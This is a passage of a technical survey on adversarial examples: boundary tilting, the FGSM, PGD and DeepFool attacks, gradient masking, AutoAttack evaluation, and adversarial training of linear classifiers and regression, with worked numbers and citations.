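Large weights that do nothing for accuracy can also make a classifier's flipping distance small. Suppose the first of two features is 1 in class +1 and −1 in class −1, and the second is always 0. Each input then gets the same score from the weights (1, 0) as from (1, 10), with a margin of 1. But the l2 norm of (1, 10) is about 10 instead of 1, so its flipping distance is about 0.1 instead of 1. An attacker facing these weights mainly changes the second feature, which never varies in the data.

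Tanay and Griffin call this boundary tilting, because the extra weight turns the boundary until it lies close to the data. They measure the tilt as the angle between the weight vector w and the line joining the class means. If the boundary passes midway between the means, its distance from each mean is h times the cosine of this angle, where h is half the distance between the means. Tilting can leave nearly all predictions unchanged even when the data vary slightly in the extra direction. In one of their calculations, the variance in that direction is a millionth of the variance in the original direction. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° then changes only 0.2% of predictions but moves the boundary about six times closer to the inputs.

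Overfitting can cause this kind of tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the half-black, half-white images with pure noise, so that no rule could classify them all reliably. An SVM with a suitable penalty on large weights misclassified some training images and had a tilt of 3°. A second SVM, with a weak penalty, fitted every training image by using tiny accidental differences between them, and its tilt was 87°. The class means were about a twentieth as far from its boundary, and barely visible, noise-like perturbations fooled it. Both SVMs used the same 10,000 pixels as features. Having so many pixels made it possible to fit the noise, and the weak penalty let the second SVM do so.

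The results on the 3s and 7s were similar. As Tanay and Griffin weakened the penalty in seven steps, the tilt rose from 4° to 83°. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting, so part of the tilt improved accuracy and the rest was overfitting. With a strong penalty, the weights looked like the average 3 minus the average 7. Tanay and Griffin see the same pattern in the logistic regression weights that *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had called hard to recognise. Karpathy also found that weaker penalties made his classifiers easier to fool. His smoothest classifier was the hardest to fool but was only 1.6% accurate. One with a very weak penalty was 2.8% accurate, but it gave the wrong class 100% confidence on altered images that looked unchanged.

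A penalty on large weights helps only if the classifier works on the original pixels. Many pipelines first divide each feature by its standard deviation s, so a weight u on the rescaled feature acts as a weight of u/s on the original one, which is very large when s is tiny. With this preprocessing, Tanay and Griffin's SVM had a test error of 1.2% but a tilt of 86°. Rescaling the data's main directions of variation instead of single pixels gave a test error of 1.5% and a tilt of almost exactly 90°. Perturbations of length 10⁻¹⁸ were then enough to change its predictions, although this figure is so small because the rescaling amplified rounding errors.

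Real data may lie near a curved surface, so the directions in which the data do not vary can change from point to point. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) point out in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* that a low-dimensional surface in a high-dimensional space leaves an attacker many directions that lead off the surface. A classifier can label every point on the surface correctly and still mislabel points very close to it.

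### How the weights change as inputs grow

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, argue that dimension matters but correct the growth rate. The εmn argument keeps m fixed as features are added. In practice, neural networks start training with random weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n, which keeps the spread of the scores constant. The attacker's shift εmn then grows like √n rather than n. The ordinary score does not grow, because random weights make its terms cancel. Tanay and Griffin's constant ratio requires weights that line up with the images, so that the terms add up.

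To test whether training lines the weights up, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged small colour photographs from 32 × 32 to as much as 256 × 256 pixels by copying pixels, and trained a separate convolutional network for each size. Accuracy was the same at every size, but the l1 norm of the loss gradient, the network counterpart of ‖w‖₁, still grew like √d after training, and the networks became easier to fool as it grew. Since copying pixels adds no information, the images cannot be the cause. Training on perturbed images weakened the effect and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

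Enlarging images made networks more vulnerable but left Tanay and Griffin's SVMs about as robust as before. A linear classifier shows how both outcomes can arise. Replacing each pixel with k copies and dividing its weight equally among them keeps the score and the l1 norm of w the same. The SVM's penalty on the squared length of w favours this equal division. Gradient descent from random weights does not equalize the copies' weights. Each update is a combination of training inputs, in which all copies of a pixel are equal, so it leaves the differences between their weights unchanged. Unless a penalty removes these differences, they remain as weight in directions where the data do not vary, which is the tilt that Tanay and Griffin describe.

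In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found a similar trend when the extra pixels held real detail instead of copies. They shrank high-resolution images to four sizes between 64 × 64 and 400 × 400 and trained 192 deep networks, each on a single size. Networks trained on larger images could generally be fooled by smaller changes per pixel. For one network design trained on perturbed images of vegetable seeds, the typical change per pixel that was enough to fool the network on 90% of the images fell from 1.6% of the brightness range at the smallest size to 0.7% at the largest. It fell by a factor of 2.4, while √d grew by a factor of 6.25. The researchers leave open whether the trend comes from the way images are distributed in high-dimensional space or from the design of the networks.

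## Gradient attacks on other models: FGSM and PGD

A neural network has no single weight vector that gives an attacker the worst perturbation, so the attacker uses the gradient at the input, which acts like a linear classifier's weights for small changes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) applies the exact linear attack to this gradient once, and projected gradient descent (PGD) applies it in many small steps. Both methods find the worst perturbation for a linear classifier but can miss it for a network.

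### One step along the gradient

Let L(x) be the model's loss on an input x with its true label, such as the logistic loss or its version for several classes, the cross-entropy. The gradient ∇L(x) lists how fast the loss rises with each feature. For a small perturbation δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x)·δ

The attacker wants the right-hand side to be as large as possible while no feature changes by more than ε. The first term is fixed, and the second is a weighted sum of the δᵢ, so this is the l∞ problem already solved for linear classifiers. Every feature moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

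δ = ε sign(∇L(x))

This is FGSM, which *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced. Under an l2 budget, the same reasoning gives δ = ε∇L/‖∇L‖₂. The attack needs only one gradient, so it is fast. On a small network for handwritten digits, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed FGSM at 20 milliseconds per image, compared with more than 4 seconds for the search that Szegedy and colleagues used.

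For logistic regression, FGSM finds the worst l∞ perturbation exactly. If m is the margin, the loss is log(1 + e^−m) and its gradient is −yw/(1 + e^m). The denominator is positive, so the sign of the gradient is −y sign(w), and FGSM's perturbation minimises the margin. It also maximises the loss, because the loss rises whenever the margin falls. FGSM's linear approximation underestimates the loss, but this doesn't change the perturbation. In the earlier example with w = (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5), x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.1) and label +1, the loss starts at 0.28. For ε = 0.3 the approximation predicts 0.56, and the true value is 0.72.

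In a network, the gradient at x + δ can point in a different direction from the gradient at x. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) notes that FGSM always finds the worst perturbation if the gradient is constant within the budget. A constant direction is enough, which is why FGSM works for logistic regression.

In early experiments, FGSM with ε = 0.25 made a maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. With ε = 0.1, a convolutional version misclassified 87.15% of the images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* treats the success of such a simple attack as evidence that networks behave almost linearly. But these figures are only lower bounds on the robust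 error. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later found that, on some data sets, FGSM failed to fool a network on some of the images even with a very large ε.

### Many small steps

PGD computes a new gradient after each small step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the usual attack for testing networks. It works as follows:

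1. Start at x, or at a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and take a step of size α. For l∞, add α sign(∇L). For l2, add α∇L/‖∇L‖₂.
3. Project the result back into the budget. For l∞, clip each feature to between xᵢ − ε and xᵢ + ε. For l2, if the total change is longer than ε, shorten it to ε without turning it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.
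5. Restart from other random points if time allows, and count the attack as successful if any run finds an error.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is called "descent" even though it increases the loss, because increasing the loss is the same as descending its negative. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, describe an earlier version, the basic iterative method. The main difference is that it doesn't use random starts.

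On the four-feature classifier with ε = 0.3, three PGD steps of 0.1 from x lower the score from 1.15 to 0.75, 0.35 and −0.05. Each step lowers it by 0.1 × ‖w‖₁ = 0.4. The attack ends at (0.3, 0.5, 0.1, 0.4), which FGSM reaches in one step, and the projection cancels any further steps. The l2 version also moves in a straight line and ends at the worst case for that norm. On a linear model, repeated steps gain nothing over one full-size step because the gradient always points the same way. A random start can weaken the attack if there are too few steps, since a feature may start 0.6 from its worst value and need six steps to reach it.

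Repeated steps pay off when the gradient turns along the path. Suppose a model gives an input with label +1 the score

1 − u + 0.2v − max(0, 2u + v − 0.25)

where u and v are the changes to its two features. The last term behaves like a hidden unit in a network and stays at zero until 2u + v exceeds 0.25. At the start, the attacker should raise the first feature and lower the second. Once the unit switches on, raising the second feature also lowers the score. With ε = 0.5 and steps of 0.1, the two attacks end in different places:

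| Attack | Change (u, v) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1 |
| PGD, 1 step | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.88 |
| PGD, 2 steps | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.76 |
| PGD, 3 steps | (0.3, −0.3) | 0.59 |
| PGD, 4 steps | (0.4, −0.2) | 0.21 |
| PGD, 5 steps | (0.5, −0.1) | −0.17 |
| FGSM | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.15 |

FGSM lowers the second feature by the full budget in its single step and leaves the prediction unchanged. PGD changes direction after the third step and flips the prediction after the fifth. With more steps, it reaches (0.5, 0.5), where the score is −0.65, the lowest within the budget.

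Real networks show the same difference. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples that changed each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20 steps. An MNIST network trained the same way with ε = 0.3 classified 95.6% of images correctly after FGSM and 89.3% after 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts.

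PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest loss within the budget, because a network's loss can have many separate peaks. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at clearly different perturbations, but with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own networks, which kept accuracies of 44.0% on CIFAR-10 and 88.5% on MNIST when later tested with the much stronger set of attacks described below. For many other defences, plain PGD greatly overestimated robustness.

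### DeepFool: solving the linear problem repeatedly

FGSM and PGD work within a fixed budget. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. With two classes and a score f, it replaces f at the current point by its linear approximation and moves to where that approximation is zero:

step = −f(x) ∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖₂²

For a linear classifier, ∇f = w, and a single step of the flipping distance reaches the boundary. For a network, the algorithm recomputes the score and gradient after each step and continues until the prediction changes. It then lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to move the input past the boundary. With several classes, each step moves toward the nearest linearised boundary. The procedure is a form of Newton's method, which finds where a curve crosses zero by repeatedly following its tangent.

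DeepFool's perturbations were about five times smaller than FGSM's on small networks and more than ten times smaller on ImageNet. Part of this difference comes from the comparison itself, which measured size in the l2 norm, for which FGSM is not designed, and used one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. Even on the four-feature linear classifier, the l∞ perturbation that reaches the boundary has an l2 length of 0.575, while the smallest l2 perturbation that reaches it has a length of 0.490.

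DeepFool can also overshoot. In the two-feature example above, it computes its first step as if the hidden unit would stay off, and moves the input by about 1. The prediction changes, so the algorithm stops, although a perturbation of length 0.40 would have been enough.

### Why training on FGSM examples can fail

Adversarial training replaces each training input with a perturbed version that raises the loss. FGSM adds little computation, while PGD with many steps can make training take ten times as much. FGSM training reduced the maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. However, Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with a large ε had no robustness to PGD.

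*Fast is better than free* (2020) gave the name "catastrophic overfitting" to the failure in which accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to zero during training. Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded one such collapse on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. Around the 23rd pass through the data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, so anyone testing only with FGSM would have seen a large improvement.

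FGSM training lowers the loss at a single perturbed point per input. A network can achieve this by becoming robust throughout the budget, or by bending its loss surface near the input so that the gradient there no longer leads to a harmful perturbation. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured this bending with the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an input and the gradient at a random point within the budget. The average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 during the collapse. For two-class logistic regression, the cosine is always 1 because every gradient is a multiple of w, so this failure cannot occur.

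The same collapse happened even in a network with just one layer of four small image filters. One of the filters had become an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise, and setting it to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. Attempts to trace the problem to particular filters in deep networks failed.

Starting FGSM from a random point delays the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that this helps mainly because it shortens the perturbations, and the linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. With ε = 8/255 and training stopped before any collapse, accuracy under PGD was 36.4% with ordinary FGSM, 45.6% with a random start, and 45.4% with no randomness but a step of 7/255. At ε = 10/255, the random start no longer prevented the collapse. Adding a penalty that keeps nearby gradients aligned did prevent it, but training took three times as long. *Understanding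 Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same collapse after training on one-step DeepFool examples, so the problem is not limited to FGSM. It also differs from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually (*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, 2025).

Researchers still disagree about what causes catastrophic overfitting. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find no systematic explanation in earlier work and compare the collapse to a backdoor, where a hidden pattern in the input triggers a particular response. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a network's weights at short intervals and found that the collapse took only about 75 training batches.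 Over a slightly longer interval, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%.

Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Moving from this average to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% to 77% of the robustness, so minimizing the loss did little to reverse the drift. Resetting the weights to their average whenever PGD accuracy dropped prevented lasting collapse in every run, but only with extra loss terms. With plain FGSM training, the average eventually drifted too and the reset failed.

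### When the gradient vanishes

Gradient attacks can fail even on logistic regression. Multiplying the weights and bias of the four-feature classifier by 100 leaves all predictions and flipping distances unchanged but raises the margin of x from 1.15 to 115. The gradient then contains the factor 1/(1 + e^115), about 10^−50, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the input unchanged, and PGD started at x never moves. A tester would conclude that the classifier withstands ε = 0.3, although the flipping distance of x is still 0.2875. Training can also enlarge the weights, because if a hyperplane separates the training data, logistic regression without a penalty on large weights can keep lowering its loss by increasing them.

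*Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) traces the apparent robustness of one defence to this kind of numerical failure. The defence pushed the network's units towards their limits, where gradients are tiny, but a slightly modified FGSM with a more stable gradient still succeeded. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a similar failure with a published CIFAR-10 network whose standard accuracy was 81.3%. An improved version of PGD on the cross-entropy loss lowered its accuracy only to 79.7%, while the same algorithm with a different loss lowered it to 41.2%. Almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was zero, and dividing the network's scores by a constant made the cross-entropy attack far more effective.

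Attacking the margin directly avoids this problem. For a two-class linear classifier, the loss −m has the gradient −yw, which does not shrink as the margin grows. With several classes, the Carlini–Wagner loss is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the true class. Extreme rescaling of the scores could still cause numerical errors, so Croce and Hein divide this loss by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all scores by a positive constant does not change the result, which they call the difference of logits ratio (logits are the scores before a network turns them into probabilities). The ratio requires at least three classes.

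Another option is to keep the cross-entropy but rescale the scores first. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) divide the scores by the gap between the highest and second-highest, then multiply by a factor chosen to minimise rounding errors. In their tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this attack was stronger than attacks using the ordinary cross-entropy or either of the two margin-based losses.

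### Masked gradients

Vanishing gradients are one form of gradient masking, in which a model has nearby adversarial examples but its gradients do not lead towards them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe three ways a defence can cause masking. It may include a step with no useful derivative, add randomness that makes each gradient noisy, or run such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They examined nine defences accepted at a major machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

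In the earlier example, where every feature is rounded to 0 or 1 before the linear classifier is applied, the score is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and FGSM does nothing. Athalye and colleagues get around this by rounding as usual when they compute the output, but treating the rounding step as if it left the input unchanged when they compute the gradient. The attack then follows the signs of w again and, with ε = 0.11, finds the drop in score that FGSM misses. For randomised defences, they average the gradient over many random draws.

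Poor attack settings can make a model look more robust than it is, as masking does. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-tests a group of CIFAR-10 networks with a reported accuracy of 48% under attack. Tripling PGD's step size reduced this to 26%, using 250 steps reduced it to 10%, and three repetitions reduced it to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, eventually reduced it to 0%.

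When a model appears robust, some checks can suggest that the attack is failing instead. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise testers to check that PGD beats FGSM, that a larger perturbation budget produces more errors, and that a very large one reduces accuracy to chance. Doubling the number of steps should make no difference if the attack has converged. Gradient-free attacks should rarely succeed where gradient attacks fail.

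These checks can reveal a flawed evaluation, but passing them does not prove that an evaluation is sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) constructed a defence that passes the usual checks even though its apparent robustness comes mainly from gradient masking.

### AutoAttack and current practice

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack to make evaluation less dependent on the tester's choices. Two are versions of PGD that start with a step size of 2ε and, when progress stalls, halve it and continue from the best point found so far. One uses the cross-entropy, and the other uses the logit ratio to target nine rival classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, linearises the decision boundary to find a small perturbation, much as DeepFool does. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes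 and uses only the model's output scores, so masked gradients do not affect it. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

For 48 of 49 published models that contain no randomness, AutoAttack measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. Using several attacks mattered because their results could differ widely. One CIFAR-10 network kept an accuracy of 89.5% against PGD on the cross-entropy but had 0% against PGD on the logit ratio. On MNIST, the random search was often stronger than all three gradient attacks.

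*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses AutoAttack to rank robust image classifiers publicly. It treats AutoAttack's result as an upper bound on robust accuracy and publishes a lower figure if another attack finds one. The ranking excludes models that have zero gradients, use randomness, or run an optimisation during classification, because no standard attack is reliable against them. Testers also see a warning to design an attack for the particular model when AutoAttack's result may be too high.

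AutoAttack was still the usual test in 2025 and 2026. Yu and colleagues call it the de facto standard, but add that it can substantially overstate the robustness of some defences, such as those that combine several networks. Like many studies of fast training, Pan's uses 10-step PGD on held-out images after each pass through the data to monitor training and choose the final weights, and AutoAttack for the reported results. His experiments also show that a weak monitoring attack can miss a failure. After the collapse described above, the network's accuracy was 86% under three-step PGD but close to zero under ten-step PGD.

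A standard package of attacks is only a first test of a new kind of defence. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) finds that simply plotting the loss around an input would have revealed a problem with one defence's original evaluation. The loss surface was full of sharp spikes, and gradient attacks get stuck on them.

### Checking attack code against the exact answer

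A high accuracy under attack may only mean that the attack has a bug. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that fixing one line of code breaks Sabre, a published defence. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying new attack code on models that are known to be vulnerable. A linear classifier is especially useful for this because the correct result is known for every input.

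The test takes a few minutes. It involves training a two-class logistic regression and comparing the share of test inputs whose margin exceeds ε‖w‖* with the accuracy that the attack code measures at the same ε. If the measured accuracy is higher than this share, the attack is too weak, perhaps because it takes too few steps or uses the wrong norm. If it is lower, the code is probably exceeding the budget. For pixels with a limited range, the exact procedures given earlier replace the simple formula.

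Comparing individual scores is even more informative. On the four-feature classifier with ε = 0.3, FGSM should lower the score by 1.2. Code that does not take the sign of the gradient lowers it by only 0.40. Repeating the test with the weights and bias multiplied by 100 shows whether the attack still works when the gradient vanishes.

The comparison should allow a small tolerance, because small disagreements are normal for inputs whose flipping distance is almost exactly ε. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) exploits rounding errors in random linear classifiers to find perturbations that change the prediction despite being slightly shorter than the computed flipping distance. This worked in about half of cases under one set of rules and about 5% under a stricter set.

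An attack can pass the test and still be too weak for a network. FGSM passes it perfectly but fails on the two-feature model above, where a single hidden unit is enough to change the gradient's direction.

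## Training a linear classifier against the worst perturbation

Adversarial training of a neural network uses an attack such as PGD to search for harmful perturbations of the training inputs. For a linear classifier, the worst-case loss has an exact formula, so training is an ordinary minimisation problem. This resembles training with a penalty on large weights, and under some conditions the two are identical.

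### The attack inside the loss

Adversarial training picks the w and b that minimise the average, over the training set, of the highest loss any permitted δ can cause. The logistic and hinge losses never rise as the margin grows, so the perturbation that lowers the margin most is also a worst one for the loss. If ℓ is the loss as a function of the margin, the problem becomes

minimise the average of ℓ(y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖*)

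For the two losses introduced earlier, each training input contributes

logistic: log(1 + e^(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖*))
hinge: max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖*)

The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. For a fixed δ, both losses are convex functions of w and b. The worst-case loss is the maximum over permitted δ, and a maximum of convex functions is convex.

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, extend the formula to practically any convex loss, including losses that rise in both directions. The attacker can shift the score by any amount between −ε‖w‖* and ε‖w‖*, and a convex function on an interval is highest at one of the two ends, so there are only two values to compare. For the squared loss in regression, the result is the square of the earlier worst-case absolute error:

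squared: (|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖*)²

### A penalty that fades

Weight decay adds a multiple of some norm of w to the training loss. Adversarial training subtracts ε‖w‖* from the margin before computing the loss, so its effect depends on the input. For the four-feature classifier used earlier, an l∞ attacker with ε = 0.3 removes 1.2 from every margin, which raises the logistic loss by very different amounts:

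| Margin before the attack | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 3.24 | 1.11 |
| 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.022 | 0.015 |

An l1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.3 would add 1.2 in every row. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* therefore describes weight decay as more pessimistic than adversarial training, because it keeps penalising the weights after the classifier has become confident. In practice, a maxout network for MNIST trained well on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25, but with l1 weight decay on its first layer, a coefficient of only 0.0025 kept the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but did not improve it.

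The penalty fades only if the classifier can become confident. If the classifier already fits the training data poorly, most inputs stay near the decision boundary or on the wrong side of it, and adversarial training makes the fit worse.

If some linear classifier withstands a budget larger than ε on every training input, the penalty can vanish. That classifier's worst-case margins are all positive, so scaling up its weights keeps lowering the logistic loss, as in ordinary training on separable data, and no finite w minimizes it. Many directions of w may achieve this, so the loss alone does not determine which classifier training will find.

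A very large ε has the opposite effect, and the best classifier then ignores the features by setting w = 0. Both losses are almost straight lines near w = 0, so moving away from it lowers the loss only if the average margin exceeds ε‖w‖*. For equally common classes with means μ₊ and μ₋, the average margin is w·(μ₊ − μ₋)/2. By the definition of the dual norm, this cannot exceed ε‖w‖* for any w once ε is at least the size of (μ₊ − μ₋)/2 in the attacker's norm. An attacker with that budget can move both class means to the same point. Under l∞, the threshold is half the largest difference between the class means in any single feature.

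### When robust training and regularised training coincide

An ordinary SVM is also the exact answer to a robust training problem, but with a different attacker. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, give the attacker one budget c to divide among all the training inputs, so that the sizes of the changes add up to at most c. If no hyperplane separates the classes, the highest total hinge loss the attacker can cause is

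total hinge loss on the unaltered inputs + c‖w‖*

At least one input is misclassified whatever w and b are, and its hinge loss rises by the full c‖w‖* if the attacker uses the whole budget on it. No other division of the budget can raise the total loss more, because the hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls. For an l2 attacker, the added term is c times the length of w. The usual SVM penalises the squared length, which gives the same classifiers at different values of the coefficient.

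Suppose three training inputs have margins of 2, 0.5 and −0.4, and ‖w‖* = 4. Their hinge losses are 0, 0.5 and 1.4, for a total of 1.9. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 shared across the three inputs can raise the total by 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, to 3.1. If the attacker can change every input by 0.3, the margins fall to 0.8, −0.7 and −1.6, and the total rises to 4.5. Adding the penalty of 1.2 once for each input would give 5.5, which is too high because the first input's margin starts well above 1 and its loss rises by only 0.2. The two totals agree only when no original margin exceeds 1.

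Xu and colleagues consider a separate perturbation budget for each input too conservative for ordinary noise, since it assumes that every training input is disturbed in the worst way at once. Separate budgets are more natural for evasion at test time, because disguising one spam message does not limit how much a spammer can change another.

There is a similar result for the lasso, a form of linear regression whose l1 penalty sets many weights exactly to zero. In *Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008), the attacker disturbs the data one feature at a time. The values of a feature across all n training examples form a column of the data table, and the attacker can add to each column any vector of l2 length up to c. The regression minimises the length of the vector of errors, r, rather than its square. In the worst case, this length is

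‖r‖₂ + c‖w‖₁

Disturbing column i changes the errors by a vector of length at most c|wᵢ|, so the length of the error vector can grow by at most c‖w‖₁. The attacker reaches this bound by shifting the errors in the direction of r with every column, or in any shared direction if r is zero. Minimising the unsquared length plus an l1 penalty is called the square-root lasso, and it gives the same solutions as the lasso once the coefficient is adjusted. Xu and colleagues also use the result to explain why so many weights are zero, because a feature essentially keeps a nonzero weight only if it remains relevant under every permitted disturbance.

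Ordinary adversarial training limits the rows of the table instead, because each example has its own budget. The differences are easiest to see side by side:

| What the budget limits | Loss under attack | Exact training objective |
|---|---|---|
| The change to each example, ε | Any decreasing convex loss of the margin | Average loss at margin minus ε‖w‖* |
| The sum of the changes to all examples, c | Total hinge loss, classes not separable | Total hinge loss + c‖w‖* |
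| The l2 change to each feature's column, c | Length of the error vector | ‖r‖₂ + c‖w‖₁ |
| The l2 size of the change to the whole table, c | Length of the error vector | ‖r‖₂ + c‖w‖₂ |

The last row is a special case of a general result in the lasso paper. For any norm used to combine the column changes into a single budget, the penalty on the weights is the dual norm.

### Linear regression under attack

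Expanding the worst-case squared loss shows how adversarially trained regression differs from the usual penalised methods. With r = y − w·x,

(|r| + ε‖w‖*)² = r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖* + ε²‖w‖*²

The last term resembles the penalty in ridge regression, which adds a multiple of the squared l2 norm. The middle term resembles a penalty on the unsquared norm, but its strength depends on the error.

The middle term reduces to an ordinary penalty when all outputs are positive, each feature averages zero, and the weights are small enough that no prediction exceeds its true value. Then |r| equals r, and its average is the average output, which does not depend on w. Ribeiro and colleagues show that l∞ adversarial training then has the same solution as the lasso for some value of the penalty, and l2 adversarial training has the same solution as ridge regression. No simple formula converts ε into that value. If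 the features have distributions symmetric about zero but the other conditions fail, the solutions are only approximately the same.

The researchers compared the methods on data about 442 diabetes patients, with ten variables such as age, blood pressure and body mass index. As ε varied, the weights from l∞ adversarial training followed almost the same paths as those of the lasso. The l2 version resembled ridge regression, but at a large enough ε all its weights became exactly zero, while ridge regression only shrinks them towards zero. Adversarial training gives zero weights exactly when

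ε ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖ / ‖y‖₁

where X is the data table with one example per row, y is the vector of outputs, and the norm in the numerator is the attacker's. If the outputs are labels of +1 and −1 in equal numbers, this is the same threshold as in classification, half the difference between the class means.

Small budgets have a less familiar effect. When there are more features than examples, many weight vectors usually fit the training outputs exactly. The one with the smallest dual norm is called the minimum-norm interpolator. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that it minimises the adversarial loss for every positive ε up to a threshold, and for no ε above it. The threshold is

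ε̄ = 1 / (n × the largest |αᵢ|)

where α is the vector that maximises α·y while keeping Xᵀα no larger than 1 in the attacker's norm.

The threshold follows from the expansion of the loss. Shrinking the weights slightly from an exact fit introduces small errors of size t. The middle term then rises by an amount proportional to εt, and the last term falls by an amount proportional to ε²t. When ε is small, the increase is larger than the decrease, so the exact fit remains best.

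With a single example, the solution jumps between an exact fit and zero. If the input has l2 length 1, the output is 1, and w is a times the input, then the square root of the adversarial loss is |1 − a| + ε|a|. This is lowest at a = 1, an exact fit, when ε is below 1, and at a = 0 when ε is above 1. Ridge regression with penalty λ gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which moves smoothly from 1 towards 0 as λ grows. In simulations with 60 examples and 200 features, adversarial training switched abruptly to an exact fit once ε fell below the calculated threshold. Ridge regression and the lasso approached an exact fit gradually and reached it only as the penalty went to zero.

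The threshold ε̄ also bounds the effect of an attack at test time. An attack with budget ε_test can raise the minimum-norm interpolator's root-mean-square test error by at most ε_test/ε̄ times the square root of the adversarial training loss at ε̄. In most of the simulations, ε̄ grew as features were added, even relative to the size of the inputs. However, the norms have to match. If the weights have the smallest l2 norm but the attack is limited in l∞, the corresponding bound grows with the square root of the number of features.

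### Choosing ε without knowing the noise

The middle term helps in ordinary regression, even if nobody attacks the model, because noisier outputs lead to larger errors and so a stronger penalty. Suppose the true outputs are a linear function of the features plus a noise vector ξ. Ribeiro and colleagues' bound on the lasso's prediction error requires a penalty above 3‖Xᵀξ‖∞/n, which doubles if the noise doubles. For l∞ adversarial training, ε has to exceed 3‖Xᵀξ‖∞/‖ξ‖₁, which stays the same because the numerator and denominator both double. For Gaussian noise, an ε proportional to √(log d / n) is enough at any noise level, and the resulting error bound is of the same order as the lasso's.

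Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) turn this into a default value for ε in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*. They simulate many Gaussian noise vectors, compute ‖Xᵀξ‖∞/‖ξ‖₁ for each, and set ε to the 95th percentile. On genetic data from 504 lines of wheat, a model trained with this default explained 35% of the variance in a plant trait, compared with 38% for a lasso tuned by cross-validation, a small difference given the uncertainty in both figures. When an attacker could change each feature by up to 0.2, the adversarially trained model did better than the lasso on all seven regression data sets tested. The difference was large for the age of abalone, where the adversarially trained model explained 18% of the variance and the lasso did worse than always predicting the mean, but small for diamond prices, where the two models explained 64% and 61%.

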